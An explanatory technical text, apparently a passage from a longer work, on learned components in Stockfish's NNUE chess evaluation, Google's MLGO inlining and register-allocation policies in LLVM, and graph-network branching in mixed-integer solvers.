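The engine doesn't evaluate every position it passes through, so the previous position's list may be missing. A patch described in *Dev Builds » 20201022-1850* (syzygy1, 2020) made the engine look further back for a usable list and update it, which avoided many full recomputations.

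### Whole-number arithmetic

Modern processors have instructions that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, and they can process more numbers per instruction when the numbers are smaller. Nasu stored the first layer's weights as 16-bit integers and the other layers' weights as 8-bit integers. A 256-bit register holds 32 of the smaller weights or 16 of the larger ones, so adding a whole column of first-layer weights takes 16 instructions.

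The Chess Programming Wiki reproduces an explanation by Ronald de Man, who carried the network over to another version of Stockfish:

1. Clip the 512 first-layer results to the range from 0 to 127, so that each fits in 8 bits. Here 127 stands for the 1 in Nasu's formula.
2. Multiply them by the 8-bit weights of the next layer, and add the products and a starting value in 32 bits, which leaves room for large sums. Divide each of the 32 results by 64 and clip it to the range from 0 to 127.
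3. Do the same with the 32 × 32 layer.
4. Multiply the 32 results by the last 32 weights, add them up with a starting value, and divide by 16 to get the score.

The program divides by 64 because it stores each weight in these layers as 64 times its real value. Suppose a unit has only two inputs, 100 and 40, with stored weights of 50 and −30 and a starting value of 640. The sum is 5,000 − 1,200 + 640 = 4,440, and dividing by 64 and rounding down gives 69.

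An 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127, so the weight it represents must be a multiple of 1/64, at least −2 and less than 2. This loses some precision, but whole-number sums are exact, so the engine can make and take back millions of moves and the updated list will still equal one computed from scratch. With floating-point arithmetic, small rounding errors would build up.

The network's inputs leave out some information that the rules depend on, such as whether a king may still castle or whether a pawn has just moved two squares and can be captured en passant. The search handles both. Hand-written code also moves the score towards zero as the game approaches the limit set by the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

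### Training on the results of search

Nobody knows the right score for most chess positions, so the first trainers used scores from the engine's own search. In its August 2020 announcement, the Stockfish team said it had trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". Training adjusts the weights so that the network's score gets closer to the search's score. The network thus learns to estimate in one pass a score that the search computed from thousands of evaluations.

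*Chess AI* (2021) calls the network a "search depth multiplier" because, when the engine searches ten moves deep and applies the network at the end, each score already reflects some of what a further search would find.

Developers can also repeat the process, because an engine with the new network gives better search results for training the next one. According to cp4space, producing the training scores takes far more computation than the training itself, because each score requires thousands of evaluations. Even so, one person or a small group could build a strong network within a few days, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

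Stockfish later got its training scores from Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network is too slow for Stockfish's search, but its speed matters little for training data, which is scored before any game is played. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the Leela team supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14, released in July 2021. The total had passed 100 billion by Stockfish 18 and reached hundreds of billions for Stockfish 19. For that version, the developers rescored every position with a strong Leela network to make the scores consistent. They also adopted quantization-aware training, which accounts during training for the later rounding to small whole numbers.

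Little theory exists about which positions belong in the training set. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) found only vague advice, with no explanation of why it worked. But the choice matters a lot, as one of Stockfish's later networks showed.

### From optional switch to sole evaluation

The network became part of Stockfish's main code on 6 August 2020, after test matches had shown an advantage of more than 80 Elo over the existing evaluation. It was off by default, and users had to download the network file separately and turn on an option to use it. The developers wanted time to test such a large change before making a release.

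On the same day, MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, made the engine a hybrid that used the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material, and the hand-written evaluation otherwise. The hand-written evaluation was faster, and a quick count is usually good enough when one side is a queen ahead. The network's more exact score matters more in balanced positions, where small differences decide the move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the change gained up to 10% in speed and 20 Elo.

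Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020 with the network built in and switched on by default. After that, the engine used the hand-written evaluation less. One later patch, Next Chess Move's *Do not use lazy evaluation inside NNUE*, raised the threshold for using it from a material difference of 682 to one of 800 on the engine's internal scale. Test games suggested that the network's better evaluations made up for the lost speed.

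In July 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. Their reasons are in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, a copy of the note that came with the change. The old code made up about a quarter of Stockfish, and nobody had improved it for five releases. The engine still used it for nearly decided positions, but the developers accepted a loss of about 2 Elo in tests to be rid of it. Removing it also left the engine with no hand-written fallback if the network went wrong. That risk was acceptable because a bad score could at worst lose a game.

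A second, smaller network, added in Stockfish 16.1, soon took over the job of scoring lopsided positions quickly. Bandihole's *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev* reproduces a January 2024 note by the network's developer, Linmiao Xu. The small network had 128 outputs per half, and Xu trained it only on positions with a large material difference. Stockfish used it when a hand-written count of the pieces showed a difference of more than 1,100 units on the engine's internal scale. Adding the network gained about 2 Elo, roughly what Stockfish had lost by removing the hand-written evaluation.

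A network for positions that are already decided is useful even in a balanced game, because the search constantly reaches lines where one side has just lost a piece, and it has to score those too.

Xu also tested the small network on its own, in all positions, against a network of the same size trained on ordinary data. The small network was 318 Elo weaker. It was useful only in the positions it had trained on, so the engine relied on the hand-written count to avoid using it in others. In June 2024, *Dev Builds » 20240601-1756* (Xu, 2024) made the threshold fall faster as pawns left the board, which gave the small network more positions, and had the engine evaluate some positions a second time.

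The main network, meanwhile, kept growing. Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a file from the period with two networks, gives it 3,072 outputs per half, twelve times as many as in 2020. Developers looked for other ways to reduce computation. Stockfish 16, for example, used a method that exploits the many zeros clipping produces.

Stockfish 18 also changed the network's inputs. The original inputs record where each piece is, so later layers have to combine several of them to detect, say, a bishop attacking a rook. The new threat inputs encode this directly, each representing a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). Other engines, including Monty and PlentyChess, had used the idea first. The change took Stockfish's developers more than half a year and gained about 14 Elo in one set of longer games.

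Such inputs make each update require more computation, since moving one piece can open or block the lines of several others. In February 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (sscg13, 2026) removed the threats against kings. This saved 13 megabytes and an average of 0.8 input changes per update, and the engine passed tests designed to catch a loss of strength. The evaluation therefore still contained hand-written knowledge, because people chose which relations between pieces the network received, although training determined how much each relation counted.

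In May 2026 the developers removed the small network too. According to anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, it still used the old inputs after the main network had moved on to new ones, so the developers had two designs to train and maintain. Without it the engine searched about 2.5% fewer positions a second and failed two tests for loss of strength. The loss was small. In the longer test, the version without the small network won 99,181 games, lost 99,760 and drew 188,057. anematode thought that an engine that had only lost speed would have done worse, which suggests that the small network's poorer scores had offset some of the strength gained from its speed.

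The developers removed the small network anyway to simplify the code. Less than a week later, Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*, deleted the hand-written piece count, which was no longer needed to choose between networks. The Stockfish 19 announcement in September 2026 said that removing the small network had improved play in positions where it used to do badly, which is compatible with a slight loss on average.

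Over these six years, the developers based their decisions on playing strength, speed and ease of maintenance. They never had to explain how the network arrived at a score. This was a reasonable way to build a chess engine, since losing a test game does no harm, but test games measure only average performance over the positions that come up in them.

### Letting the search correct the network

After searching a position, the engine has both the network's direct score for it and a score from further down the search tree. The search score is usually better. Correction history uses the difference between the two to adjust later scores.

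The idea relies on errors that repeat. As an engine author explains on Lichess, a chess website, the evaluation is often off by about the same amount in positions with similar features, such as the same pawns on the same squares. Stockfish took the method from an engine called Caissa. In the version described in Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, the engine keeps a number C for each pawn structure:

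adjusted score = network's score + C / 32

The engine raises C when a search finishes with a score above the network's and reduces it when the score is lower, giving more weight to deeper searches. It leaves out some misleading results, such as those where a capture made the position so good that the search stopped early. A single update can change C by at most half its maximum, and the adjustment cannot exceed 32 internal units. By comparison, the small network took over at a material difference of 1,100 units.

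Suppose the network gives a blocked position a score of +60, but the search returns only +40. The engine lowers C for that pawn structure without changing the network's weights. If it later reaches another position with the same pawns and the network's score is +55, it might use +50 instead. This adjustment can affect futility pruning and similar shortcuts as well as the final comparison of moves, because they also depend on the evaluation.

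In September 2024 another developer, Shawn Xu, added more tables of this kind (*Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, 2024). One is indexed by the positions of the kings, rooks and queens, another by the positions of the kings, knights and bishops, and a third by the positions of all of one side's pieces except pawns. The ideas came from two other engines, Sirius and Starzix. Xu tuned the weight of each table automatically over 75,000 games.

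The correction is a small hand-written check on the network that works even when nobody knows why a particular score is wrong. But it still depends on the network, because the search result is usually a network score too, from a position a few moves later. If the network overrates all the positions in a line by the same amount, the two scores agree and C doesn't change. The correction is better grounded when the search reaches a result decided by the rules, such as checkmate, stalemate or a draw by repetition.

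### Positions the network misjudges

Fortresses are the best-known example of such a shared error. In a fortress, the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't break in, however much extra material it has. The position is a draw, but it looks winning for the stronger side. Nothing changes for dozens of moves, so the search keeps reaching positions that look just as winning as the first.

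*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between Stockfish and Leela in which Leela built a fortress in a lost position. Stockfish scored one position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds roughly to a 99% chance of winning, but the game was a draw. Without any search, a 240-million-parameter network from the same project put the probability of a draw at 76% and strongly favored the only move that held it. Stockfish's smaller network did not detect the fortress, and more searching did not correct its evaluation.

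In another game, Leela trapped a white rook. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its score turned against White only several moves later.

*Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on variations of a fortress puzzle associated with the mathematician Roger Penrose. Stockfish recognised some as draws, especially those with few moves to calculate, and missed others. The paper suggests that engines may misjudge positions once the material difference passes a certain threshold. But the Stockfish releases of the time still used the hand-written evaluation when the difference was large, so some of these mistakes may have come from that evaluation rather than the network.

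The small network caused a similar problem. While testing its removal, the developers found a game in which Stockfish seemed to misjudge a fortress because the material difference sent every position in it to the small network. The shell's rule for choosing a network was based on the assumption that a side with so much extra material had practically won, which is false in a fortress. The fault therefore lay partly in that rule, and a better main network would not have fixed it.

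According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, correction history and other search changes made the engine significantly better at evaluating fortresses and detecting stalemates. The announcement gives no figures, and the gain in Elo would be a poor measure of this improvement because fortresses are too rare to affect Elo much.

Other errors do not depend on a special kind of position. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights, where rotating or reflecting the board does not change the result. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, Stockfish 15.1 with its network scored the original and transformed boards more than 0.5 apart in 1.8% of cases. According to the paper, converting Stockfish's scores to this scale exaggerates the differences. With the hand-written evaluation, the figure was 0.4%, but that search covered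 4.1 million positions per move, compared with 81,000 for the network. When both searched 81,000, the hand-written evaluation was much less consistent than the network.

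## Training and shipping a learned policy in a compiler: MLGO in LLVM

Stockfish's developers could train their network on scores from a deeper search, but the Google engineers who set out to replace LLVM's inlining rules had no comparable source of good answers. In July 2022, Trofin and colleagues gave an example in which one function calls a second, which calls a third, and the code shrinks only if the compiler inlines both calls. Neither decision is right or wrong by itself. The engineers couldn't test every combination of decisions, because 30 calls already allow more than a billion combinations and real programs have thousands of calls. They therefore had to train the network by compiling the same code many times with different choices and comparing the results.

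This takes an enormous number of measurements, so MLGO ("machine learning guided optimization") began with code size, which can be measured quickly and without noise. Trofin said in a 2023 lecture, *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, that measuring speed takes isolated machines, slow builds and runs, and benchmarks that resemble real use. Small code is also valuable on phones and other devices with little storage. Trofin and colleagues expected some of the lessons to carry over to speed, since inlining for speed partly involves keeping frequently used code small.

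### Inlining as a series of decisions

The inliner visits the calls in a program in a fixed order. Trofin and colleagues describe its work as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choices:

- The state s is the current call graph, which records which functions call which, together with the call under consideration.
- The action a is 1 (inline) or 0 (don't inline).
- The next state involves no chance, because the compiler simply updates the call graph and moves on to the next call.
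- The reward r is the number of bytes of machine code that the action saves.

If S stands for a function's size in machine code, the reward is:

r = 0, if a = 0

r = S(caller before) − S(caller after), if a = 1 and the inlined function remains

r = S(caller before) − S(caller after) + S(inlined function), if a = 1 and the compiler can delete that function

The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward R.

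In an example with invented sizes, a caller has 200 bytes and the function it calls has 60. After inlining and simplification, the caller has 215 bytes. If other code still calls the function, the compiler must keep it, and the reward is 200 − 215 = −15. If this was the only remaining call, the compiler deletes the function, and the reward is 200 − 215 + 60 = +45.

Suppose three such callers share the function. Inlining all three calls gives a total reward of −15 − 15 + 45 = +15, and the program shrinks from 660 bytes to 645. A policy that maximized only the immediate reward would not inline the first call, so it would miss this saving.

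Neither this state nor this reward was usable in practice. Encoding the whole call graph at every call would take too much computation, so Trofin and colleagues replaced it with 11 numbers. Six give, for both the caller and the called function, the number of basic blocks (stretches of code without jumps), the number of those blocks that run only under some condition, and the number of places that use the function. Three describe the call itself, including how many of its arguments are constants. The last two count the functions and calls in the whole module, the unit that LLVM compiles at one time. The hand-written rules had used roughly the same information.

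The reward for a single inlining decision was hard to measure because the inliner works on intermediate code. The compiler produces machine code only later, and by then more inlining may have changed the function again, so the function's machine-code size is unknown when the decision is made. Trofin and colleagues instead trained on the sum of all the rewards, which is easy to measure because it is the difference between the module's size when compiled without inlining and its size when compiled with it.

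### Two training methods

The first method, policy gradient, compiles code with the current policy and then adjusts the network's weights θ according to the result. In its basic form, with n compilations, the update is:

θ ← θ + α · (1/n) · Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Rᵢ is the number of bytes saved in compilation i, and Bᵢ is the number that LLVM's hand-written rules save on the same code. The inner sum is the direction to move the weights to make all the decisions in that compilation more likely. The constant α sets the step size.

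If the hand-written rules save 1,000 bytes on a module and the policy saves 1,200, the factor is +200, and the update makes every decision in that compilation somewhat more likely. If the policy saves only 900, the factor is −100, and every decision becomes less likely. A bad decision in a good compilation is therefore reinforced along with the good ones. Over many compilations these errors mostly average out, because bad decisions occur more often in compilations with poor totals. But Trofin and colleagues acknowledge that training on totals requires more data and may produce a worse policy than training on separate rewards. The version they used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adds several refinements to this formula.

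Training needs some randomness, because otherwise the policy would make the same choices on a module every time and there would be no alternatives to compare. Before shipping the policy, engineers must remove this randomness and test the policy again.

The network first learns to imitate LLVM's hand-written rules, which supply an answer for every call. Trial and error then starts from a policy about as good as the one it is meant to replace, rather than from random weights.

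The second method, evolution strategies, ignores the individual decisions. It makes random changes to the weights, compiles with each changed version and moves the weights towards the changes that worked best:

θ ← θ + α · 1/(nσ) · Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

Each εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight; σ sets the size of the changes, and F is the number of bytes saved. Suppose the network had a single weight of 0.50, and the method tried 0.51 and 0.49 (σ = 0.01, with ε equal to 1 and −1). If the first saved 1,200 bytes and the second 900, the sum would be 1,200 − 900 = 300, so the weight would rise.

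This method is simpler to build because it needs only the final size, not a log of the decisions. It is also easier to apply to other parts of a compiler, but it takes far more computation. Trofin and colleagues trained three policies on a Google search application and compared the resulting machine code with that from -Oz, LLVM's most aggressive setting for reducing code size.

| | Policy gradient | Evolution strategies | Evolution strategies, deeper network |
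|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the hidden layers | 40, 20 | 40, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Reduction in code size | 4.95% | 3.74% | 5.94% |
| Parallel data collection | 100 | 488 | 488 |
| Training time | about 12 hours | about 60 hours | about 150 hours |

Multiplying the last two rows gives 1,200, 29,280 and 73,200 hours of data collection. With the same network, evolution strategies needed about 24 times as much data collection as policy gradient and did worse. The deeper network gained one more percentage point but needed 61 times as much data collection as policy gradient.

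Google's engineers also tried to recover the separate rewards by training a second model to estimate a function's machine-code size from its intermediate code. The model's inputs were counts of each kind of instruction, 137 hand-picked pairs of consecutive instructions and nine more general properties. Grossman (2025), in *[llvm] [MLGO] Delete InlineSizeEstimatorAnalysis (PR #167271)*, proposed removing the estimator's code from LLVM, explaining that the team had moved away from such training and that nobody had used the code for a couple of years.

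### Results on other programs and later code

The search application, which contained more than 28,000 modules, supplied both the training data and the figures in the table, so tests on other software are better evidence. Trofin and colleagues applied the three policies to three other Google applications, to Clang (LLVM's own compiler for C and C++) and to the SPEC 2006 benchmark programs. All three reduced code size, by up to 7%, and usually ranked in the same order as on the search application.

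Four months later, after developers had changed both the programs and the compiler, the same policies still produced smaller code than -Oz, though some of the gains had shrunk. This matters because having to retrain a policy every few weeks would burden every team that used it.

Some of the saving was also possible without machine learning. Slides from a talk published by LLVM (2025) describe hand-written speculative inlining, which ignores LLVM's usual thresholds and tries inlining wherever possible. It made code up to about 4% smaller, but builds took longer. This result and MLGO's come from different test programs and baselines, so they don't show which method is better, but people could write better rules than the ones MLGO beat.

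### Register allocation

The second learned policy chooses which value loses its register when none is free. Ghiban (2026), in *[mlir] Add TOSA -> EmitC tests for MLGO mock models (PR #211833)*, includes a stripped-down version of the model for testing. The test model takes a mask, a list of 33 numbers that marks the available options, and outputs the position in that list of the value to evict. A working model also receives properties of the candidates.

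The allocator also needs a limit on evictions, because two live ranges could otherwise keep evicting each other from the same register. By default, the code in LLVM's *MLRegAllocEvictAdvisor.cpp* allows each live range to be evicted at most 100 times.

The aim here is speed, but benchmark runs would be too slow and noisy for training. Trofin and colleagues proposed counting the moves the allocator adds to a function, weighting each move by how often it runs. Suppose evicting one value puts a store and a load inside a loop that runs 1,000 times, for a weighted count of 2,000, while evicting another adds three moves outside the loop, for a count of 3. The second choice then gets the higher reward. The frequencies come from profiles, which record how often each part of a program ran in earlier use.

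This estimate of running time is rough because it leaves out caches and the way processors overlap instructions. Trofin adds in the lecture that profiles lose precision when the compiler inlines and rearranges code. The estimate doesn't need to match the real running time, as long as it rises and falls with it. Even so, Trofin calls measuring performance the main challenge, and slides published by LLVM (2023) describe scoring as the most important problem in training a policy.

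Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[RFC] MLGO Regalloc*, reported that the learned policy let selected Google datacenter applications answer 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. This gain is smaller than the saving in code size, but Trofin said in his lecture that even half a percent matters a lot to Google because it reduces the hardware and power needed.

### Where Google uses the policies

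Trofin's lecture gives the dates for the following deployments, and Trofin and colleagues reported the effects in July 2022.

| Product | Learned decision | In use since | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchsia, a Google operating system for devices | Inlining for size | about 2020 | C++ code 6.3% smaller |
| Chrome on Android | Inlining for size | mid-2022 | – |
| Google's cloud infrastructure, for a boot partition of fixed size | Inlining for size | 2022 | – |
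| Services such as Search and Bigtable | Register eviction | 2022 | 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second on a set of datacenter applications |

The gain in queries per second had lasted for months after deployment. In *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, slides for a November 2022 panel, Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues report size savings of up to 20%. They don't identify the program or the baseline, so the figure is hard to compare with the earlier 7%.

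In Chrome, the learned inliner also reduced speed, which its reward did not measure. A Chromium experiment changed the browser's build settings to turn the inliner off in builds for high-end devices, which raised the score on the Speedometer 2.0 benchmark by about 2%. According to the note with the change, this was because the policy had learned to reduce size, not to increase speed.

Early tests had not shown this. The original proposal of April 2020, *a practical mechanism for applying Machine Learning for optimization policies in LLVM*, reported that the smaller programs ran slightly faster, with a total SPEC 2006 score 1.75% higher. But training did not account for speed, so a browser was not guaranteed to run faster too.

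### Making the policy safe to ship

A compiler has to be correct, fast enough and deterministic, meaning that the same compiler, settings and source code always produce bit-identical output. In his lecture, Trofin calls these requirements "antithetic to ML". MLGO protects correctness by letting the model choose only among legal options, while speed and determinism depend on how the engineers build and release the compiler.

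Determinism matters because large projects reuse earlier compilation results wherever the source hasn't changed. If a policy kept learning while people used the compiler, the same file could compile differently from one day to the next, so Trofin and colleagues rule out any training in normal use.

When engineers build the compiler for release, they translate the trained network into machine code, with its weights as constants, and link it into the compiler. Users don't have to install a machine-learning library or add a step to their builds. A new policy can reach them only in a new version of the compiler, which goes through the usual release process.

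A fixed network also takes a fixed amount of work per decision. On one large module, Trofin and colleagues measured a 10% increase in inlining time, mostly from computing the inputs. Since inlining accounts for 10% to 15% of compile time, the total rose by about 1%. Memory use went up by 0.65%, and the compiler grew by 115 kilobytes, or 0.08%.

LLVM's documentation describes how the compiler and the policy can change separately. Developers can add an input while the compiler still contains an older model, and the compiler will compute the new value even though the model doesn't use it. To remove an input, they first have to train a model that works without it.

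The learned policies are also optional. Unless someone turns them on, LLVM uses its hand-written rules, which remain in the code as a fallback.

That fallback is useful when a late change to a program makes the policy misbehave just before a release. With no time for a proper investigation, an engineer who has found the module responsible has several options, according to Trofin and colleagues:

- Mark functions in the source code for inlining or against it.
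- Turn the optimization off for that module.
- Go back to an earlier policy, or to the hand-written rules, for that module.
- Train a special policy on the problem module alone and compile only that module with it. One powerful workstation can train a reasonable policy within a day.

Most of these options existed before MLGO. The engineer can no longer adjust the policy's thresholds, because a neural network has none, but can now train a replacement.

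For a lasting repair, engineers later add the problem case to the training data and retrain the policy. If that fails, they look for a program property the policy needs but doesn't receive. As a last resort, they ask a machine-learning specialist to try another training method. Trofin and colleagues had little experience with these steps when they described them, and based the plan partly on other fields.

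### A policy that nobody can read

Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up on making the policy's decisions understandable to people, because they expected better decisions from a network that combined more program properties than a readable rule could. Earlier researchers had trained a decision tree for inlining, which is easier to maintain because an engineer can follow each test it applies.

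The loss from replacing the old rules with a learned policy is limited, because correctness doesn't depend on the policy and the old rules were also hard to follow after years of adjustments. Engineers can still inspect the network's inputs and outputs and measure the resulting program.

Repairs are harder, however, because retraining can alter decisions anywhere, whereas an engineer who changes a hand-written threshold can often work out which other calls the change will affect. To find out what retraining changed, engineers have to recompile everything and measure it. Trofin and colleagues argued that retraining with extra inputs shouldn't normally make results worse on the programs already in the training data, but that argument doesn't cover programs outside it. By November 2022, Doerfert and colleagues were calling maintainability the "make or break" issue, and how to tell when a model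 needs retraining and how to fix a regression were still on their list of open questions.

Giving up readability was sensible for Google, which had the data and machines to retrain the policy and could return to the hand-written rules at any time. If a small team downloads someone else's policy and can't retrain the network, it can do little about a bad decision except work around it or turn the policy off. To avoid this problem, *Magellan* (2026) uses a language model to write inlining rules as ordinary C++ code.

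### MLGO in 2026

LLVM's documentation still lists only two learned heuristics, inlining for size and register eviction, but others exist. Amir Ashouri of Huawei, one of the panelists in 2022, had trained an inliner for speed. To avoid running benchmarks during training, Ashouri first trained a model on more than 300,000 inlining configurations to predict how much faster a function would become, and used its predictions as the reward.

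MLGO's inputs have changed more than its list of heuristics. By October 2025, the inliner used 32 hand-picked inputs, according to VenkataKeerthy's *Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* (2025). Many are parts of the old heuristic. Those in Ghiban's test model include LLVM's inlining threshold, its bonus for the last call to a function and its penalties for certain kinds of jumps and calls. The network therefore combines much of the same information in a new way, and LLVM's developers still have to maintain the code that computes it.

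Code embeddings could eventually replace some of this work. An embedding represents a piece of code as a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. LLVM now includes IR2Vec, which learns a vector for each kind of instruction, data type and operand by predicting missing parts of instructions from the rest. The compiler looks up these vectors in a small table (about 64 entries in the original proposal) and combines them into one for the whole function, so it doesn't have to run another neural network.

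That proposal, *[RFC] Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings* (2025), compared two policies trained on about 50,000 modules. One received only the hand-picked inputs, and the other also received embeddings. The table gives machine code size in megabytes. The baseline is -Os, which reduces code size less aggressively than -Oz.

| Program | -Os | With the hand-picked inputs | With embeddings added |
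|---|---|---|---|
| First Google program | 121.3 | 117.1 | 116.1 |
| Second Google program | 721.7 | 714.5 | 698.5 |
| Clang | 116.0 | 113.5 | 111.6 |
| opt, LLVM's tool for running optimizations | 101.9 | 103.04 | 99.1 |

The policy without embeddings made opt about 1% larger than the hand-written rules did, so a policy that helps on most programs can still make a particular one larger. With embeddings, the policy made opt almost 3% smaller than the rules did, and the other three results also improved. Adding embeddings didn't always make the finished file smaller. The first Google program had a total size of 135.6 megabytes with or without them.

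Embeddings have been less successful for register allocation so far. Grossman told the 2022 panel that instruction embeddings alone could roughly match the existing allocator but had brought no further speedup. In November 2025, Grossman (2025), in *[llvm] [MLGO] Fully Remove MLRegalloc Experimental Features (PR #168252)*, removed the experimental features from the learned allocator. VenkataKeerthy planned to try again with a version of IR2Vec for machine-level code. Vocabulary size is a difficulty there, because the common x86 processors have about 6,800 kinds of instruction even after grouping, whereas IR2Vec's vocabulary has only about 100 entries.

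People outside Google still find MLGO hard to use and to check. *[RFC] MLGO*, which summarizes a developers' meeting in November 2025, called for an open benchmark and a fully documented training setup. The Chrome tests were a poor substitute because outsiders couldn't easily verify that a policy for reducing code size hadn't slowed the browser. In February 2026, a user asked on the *llvm-mlgo* mailing list how to get the register-allocation model. Someone replied, pointing to a separate download page for trained models and warning that "mileage may vary for retraining".

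Building a compiler with a learned policy has also required TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, although the finished compiler doesn't need it. LLVM's developers are replacing this step with their own tools, and Ghiban's tests from July 2026 are part of that work. Patches by Mandalapu (2026), in *[libc] [llvm] [libc[ Implement `execle` (PR #217213)*]] would let one compiler contain several models, with a setting to choose among them and the hand-written rules as the default.

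In *mlgo AOT*, Trofin (mtrofin on GitHub) has suggested going further and keeping the weights in a separate file. Users could then change the policy without rebuilding the compiler, and LLVM could come with a reasonably good network that people could train further without a machine-learning library. The compiled programs would still be correct, but one of the original safeguards would be weaker because a new policy would no longer have to arrive as part of a tested compiler release. To keep builds reproducible, a team would have to record which weights file it used along with the compiler version.

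## Learning to branch in mixed-integer solvers

In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers and others can be fractions. Most researchers in integer programming have trained models to imitate strong branching, which gives them good decisions to train on. Google's engineers had no source of correct decisions for inlining.

### Strong branching

Strong branching, as described earlier, solves the relaxations on both sides of every possible split and picks the variable that tightens the bound most. Suppose the current relaxation has a profit of z, and rounding the variable down or up lowers it to z⁻ or z⁺. Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, give the standard score, which for a maximization problem is:

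score = max(z − z⁻, ε) × max(z − z⁺, ε)

The small constant ε, such as 10⁻⁶, keeps the score above 0 when the bound on one side doesn't change. Multiplying the two drops favors variables that tighten the bound on both sides. For example, drops of 4 and 4 score 16, while drops of 10 and 1 score only 10. This preference helps because the solver has to finish both sides, and a side whose bound has barely moved is almost as hard as the problem before the split.

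Suppose the workshop from the first section now has 27 hours of labour and 7 sheets of wood. The relaxation gives 3.25 cabinets and 1.875 desks, for a profit of 23.75, so both variables are candidates for branching.

| Candidate | Profit if rounded down | Profit if rounded up | Drops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinets | 23 (at most 3) | 23 (at least 4) | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Desks | 23.17 (at most 1) | 23 (at least 2) | 0.58 and 0.75 | 0.44 |

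Strong branching picks the number of cabinets as the variable to branch on. With at most 3 cabinets, the relaxation gives a whole-number plan of 3 cabinets and 2 desks, worth 23. The case with at least 4 cabinets can't beat 23, so the search ends with three nodes. Branching on desks would have taken five nodes, because the case with at most 1 desk has a bound of 23.17 and the solver would have had to split it again.

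To find the better split, however, strong branching solved five relaxations, the original and four trial ones, which is as many as the worse split would have needed. With 1,000 candidates, it would solve 2,000 trial relaxations at a single node and use only two of them. On medium-sized problems of one type, Gasse and colleagues found that strong branching needed about 171 nodes and took 411 seconds, while the default rule of SCIP, a widely used open-source solver, needed 1,741 nodes but took only 60 seconds.

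SCIP's default rule saves time by using pseudocosts, which record how much the bound changed per unit of rounding in earlier splits on the same variable. If rounding the number of cabinets down by 0.5 reduced the profit by 1 in an earlier split, the rule estimates that rounding from 3.25 to 3 will reduce the profit by 0.5. SCIP relies on these estimates only for variables it has branched on often enough, and uses strong branching for the others.

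### A network that imitates strong branching

Gasse and colleagues trained a network to predict which variable strong branching would pick, so that it could choose without solving any trial relaxations. They decided against trial and error, the method behind MLGO, because an untrained branching rule produces enormous trees, which would make every early attempt very slow.

The network's input is a graph with one node for each variable and one for each constraint. An edge joins each variable to every constraint it appears in and is labelled with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. In the workshop example, the variable nodes are cabinets and desks, and the constraint nodes are labour and wood. The edges from cabinets and desks to labour are labelled 6 and 4, and their edges to wood are labelled 1 and 2. The nodes also hold numbers, such as the profit per cabinet, the 27 available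 hours and each variable's value in the current relaxation.

The network passes information from the variables to the constraints and then back:

cᵢ ← f(cᵢ, Σⱼ g(cᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

vⱼ ← f′(vⱼ, Σᵢ g′(cᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ))

Here cᵢ is the list of numbers for constraint i, vⱼ is the list for variable j, and eᵢⱼ is the data on the edge between them. The sums cover only connected nodes, and f, g, f′ and g′ are small trained networks. In the workshop example, the labour node first combines its own numbers with those of cabinets and desks. The cabinet node then receives the results from labour and wood, so its list reflects that desks need the same labour hours. Another small network turns each variable's list into a score, and the program uses the scores to compute a probability for each permitted variable.

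The method applies the same small networks to every node, so it works on problems of any size, and the order of the variables and constraints doesn't matter. It adds the incoming numbers instead of averaging them, which lets the network count how many constraints a variable appears in. A version that averaged them took about 7% longer on large problems.

According to Bayramoğlu and colleagues, the permitted variables included some that already had whole-number values but that the solver had not yet fixed. Splitting on a yes-or-no variable of this kind can be wasteful, but it can't cause the endless repetition described earlier, because both sides of the split fix the variable.

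Training minimizes the following loss over N recorded decisions:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π(a* | s)

π(a* | s) is the probability that the network, with weights θ, gives to strong branching's choice a* in situation s. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. For each of four problem families, Gasse and colleagues recorded 100,000 decisions from 10,000 randomly generated problems and trained a separate network. On new problems of the same size, the network's first choice matched strong branching's between 57% and 71% of the time.

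The network then chose the branching variables in SCIP. The table shows results for the hardest problems, which were three or four times as large as those in the training data. Times are averages over 100 attempts, each limited to one hour, and the node counts leave out problems that some of the rules couldn't finish.

| Problem family | SCIP's rule, seconds | Network, seconds | SCIP's rule, nodes | Network, nodes |
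|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering: find the cheapest sets that together include every item | 1,677 | 1,490 | 47,299 | 29,981 |
| Combinatorial auction: accept the most valuable bids that don't conflict | 136 | 114 | 5,511 | 5,169 |
| Facility location: choose which sites to open to serve customers cheaply | 632 | 563 | 110 | 338 |
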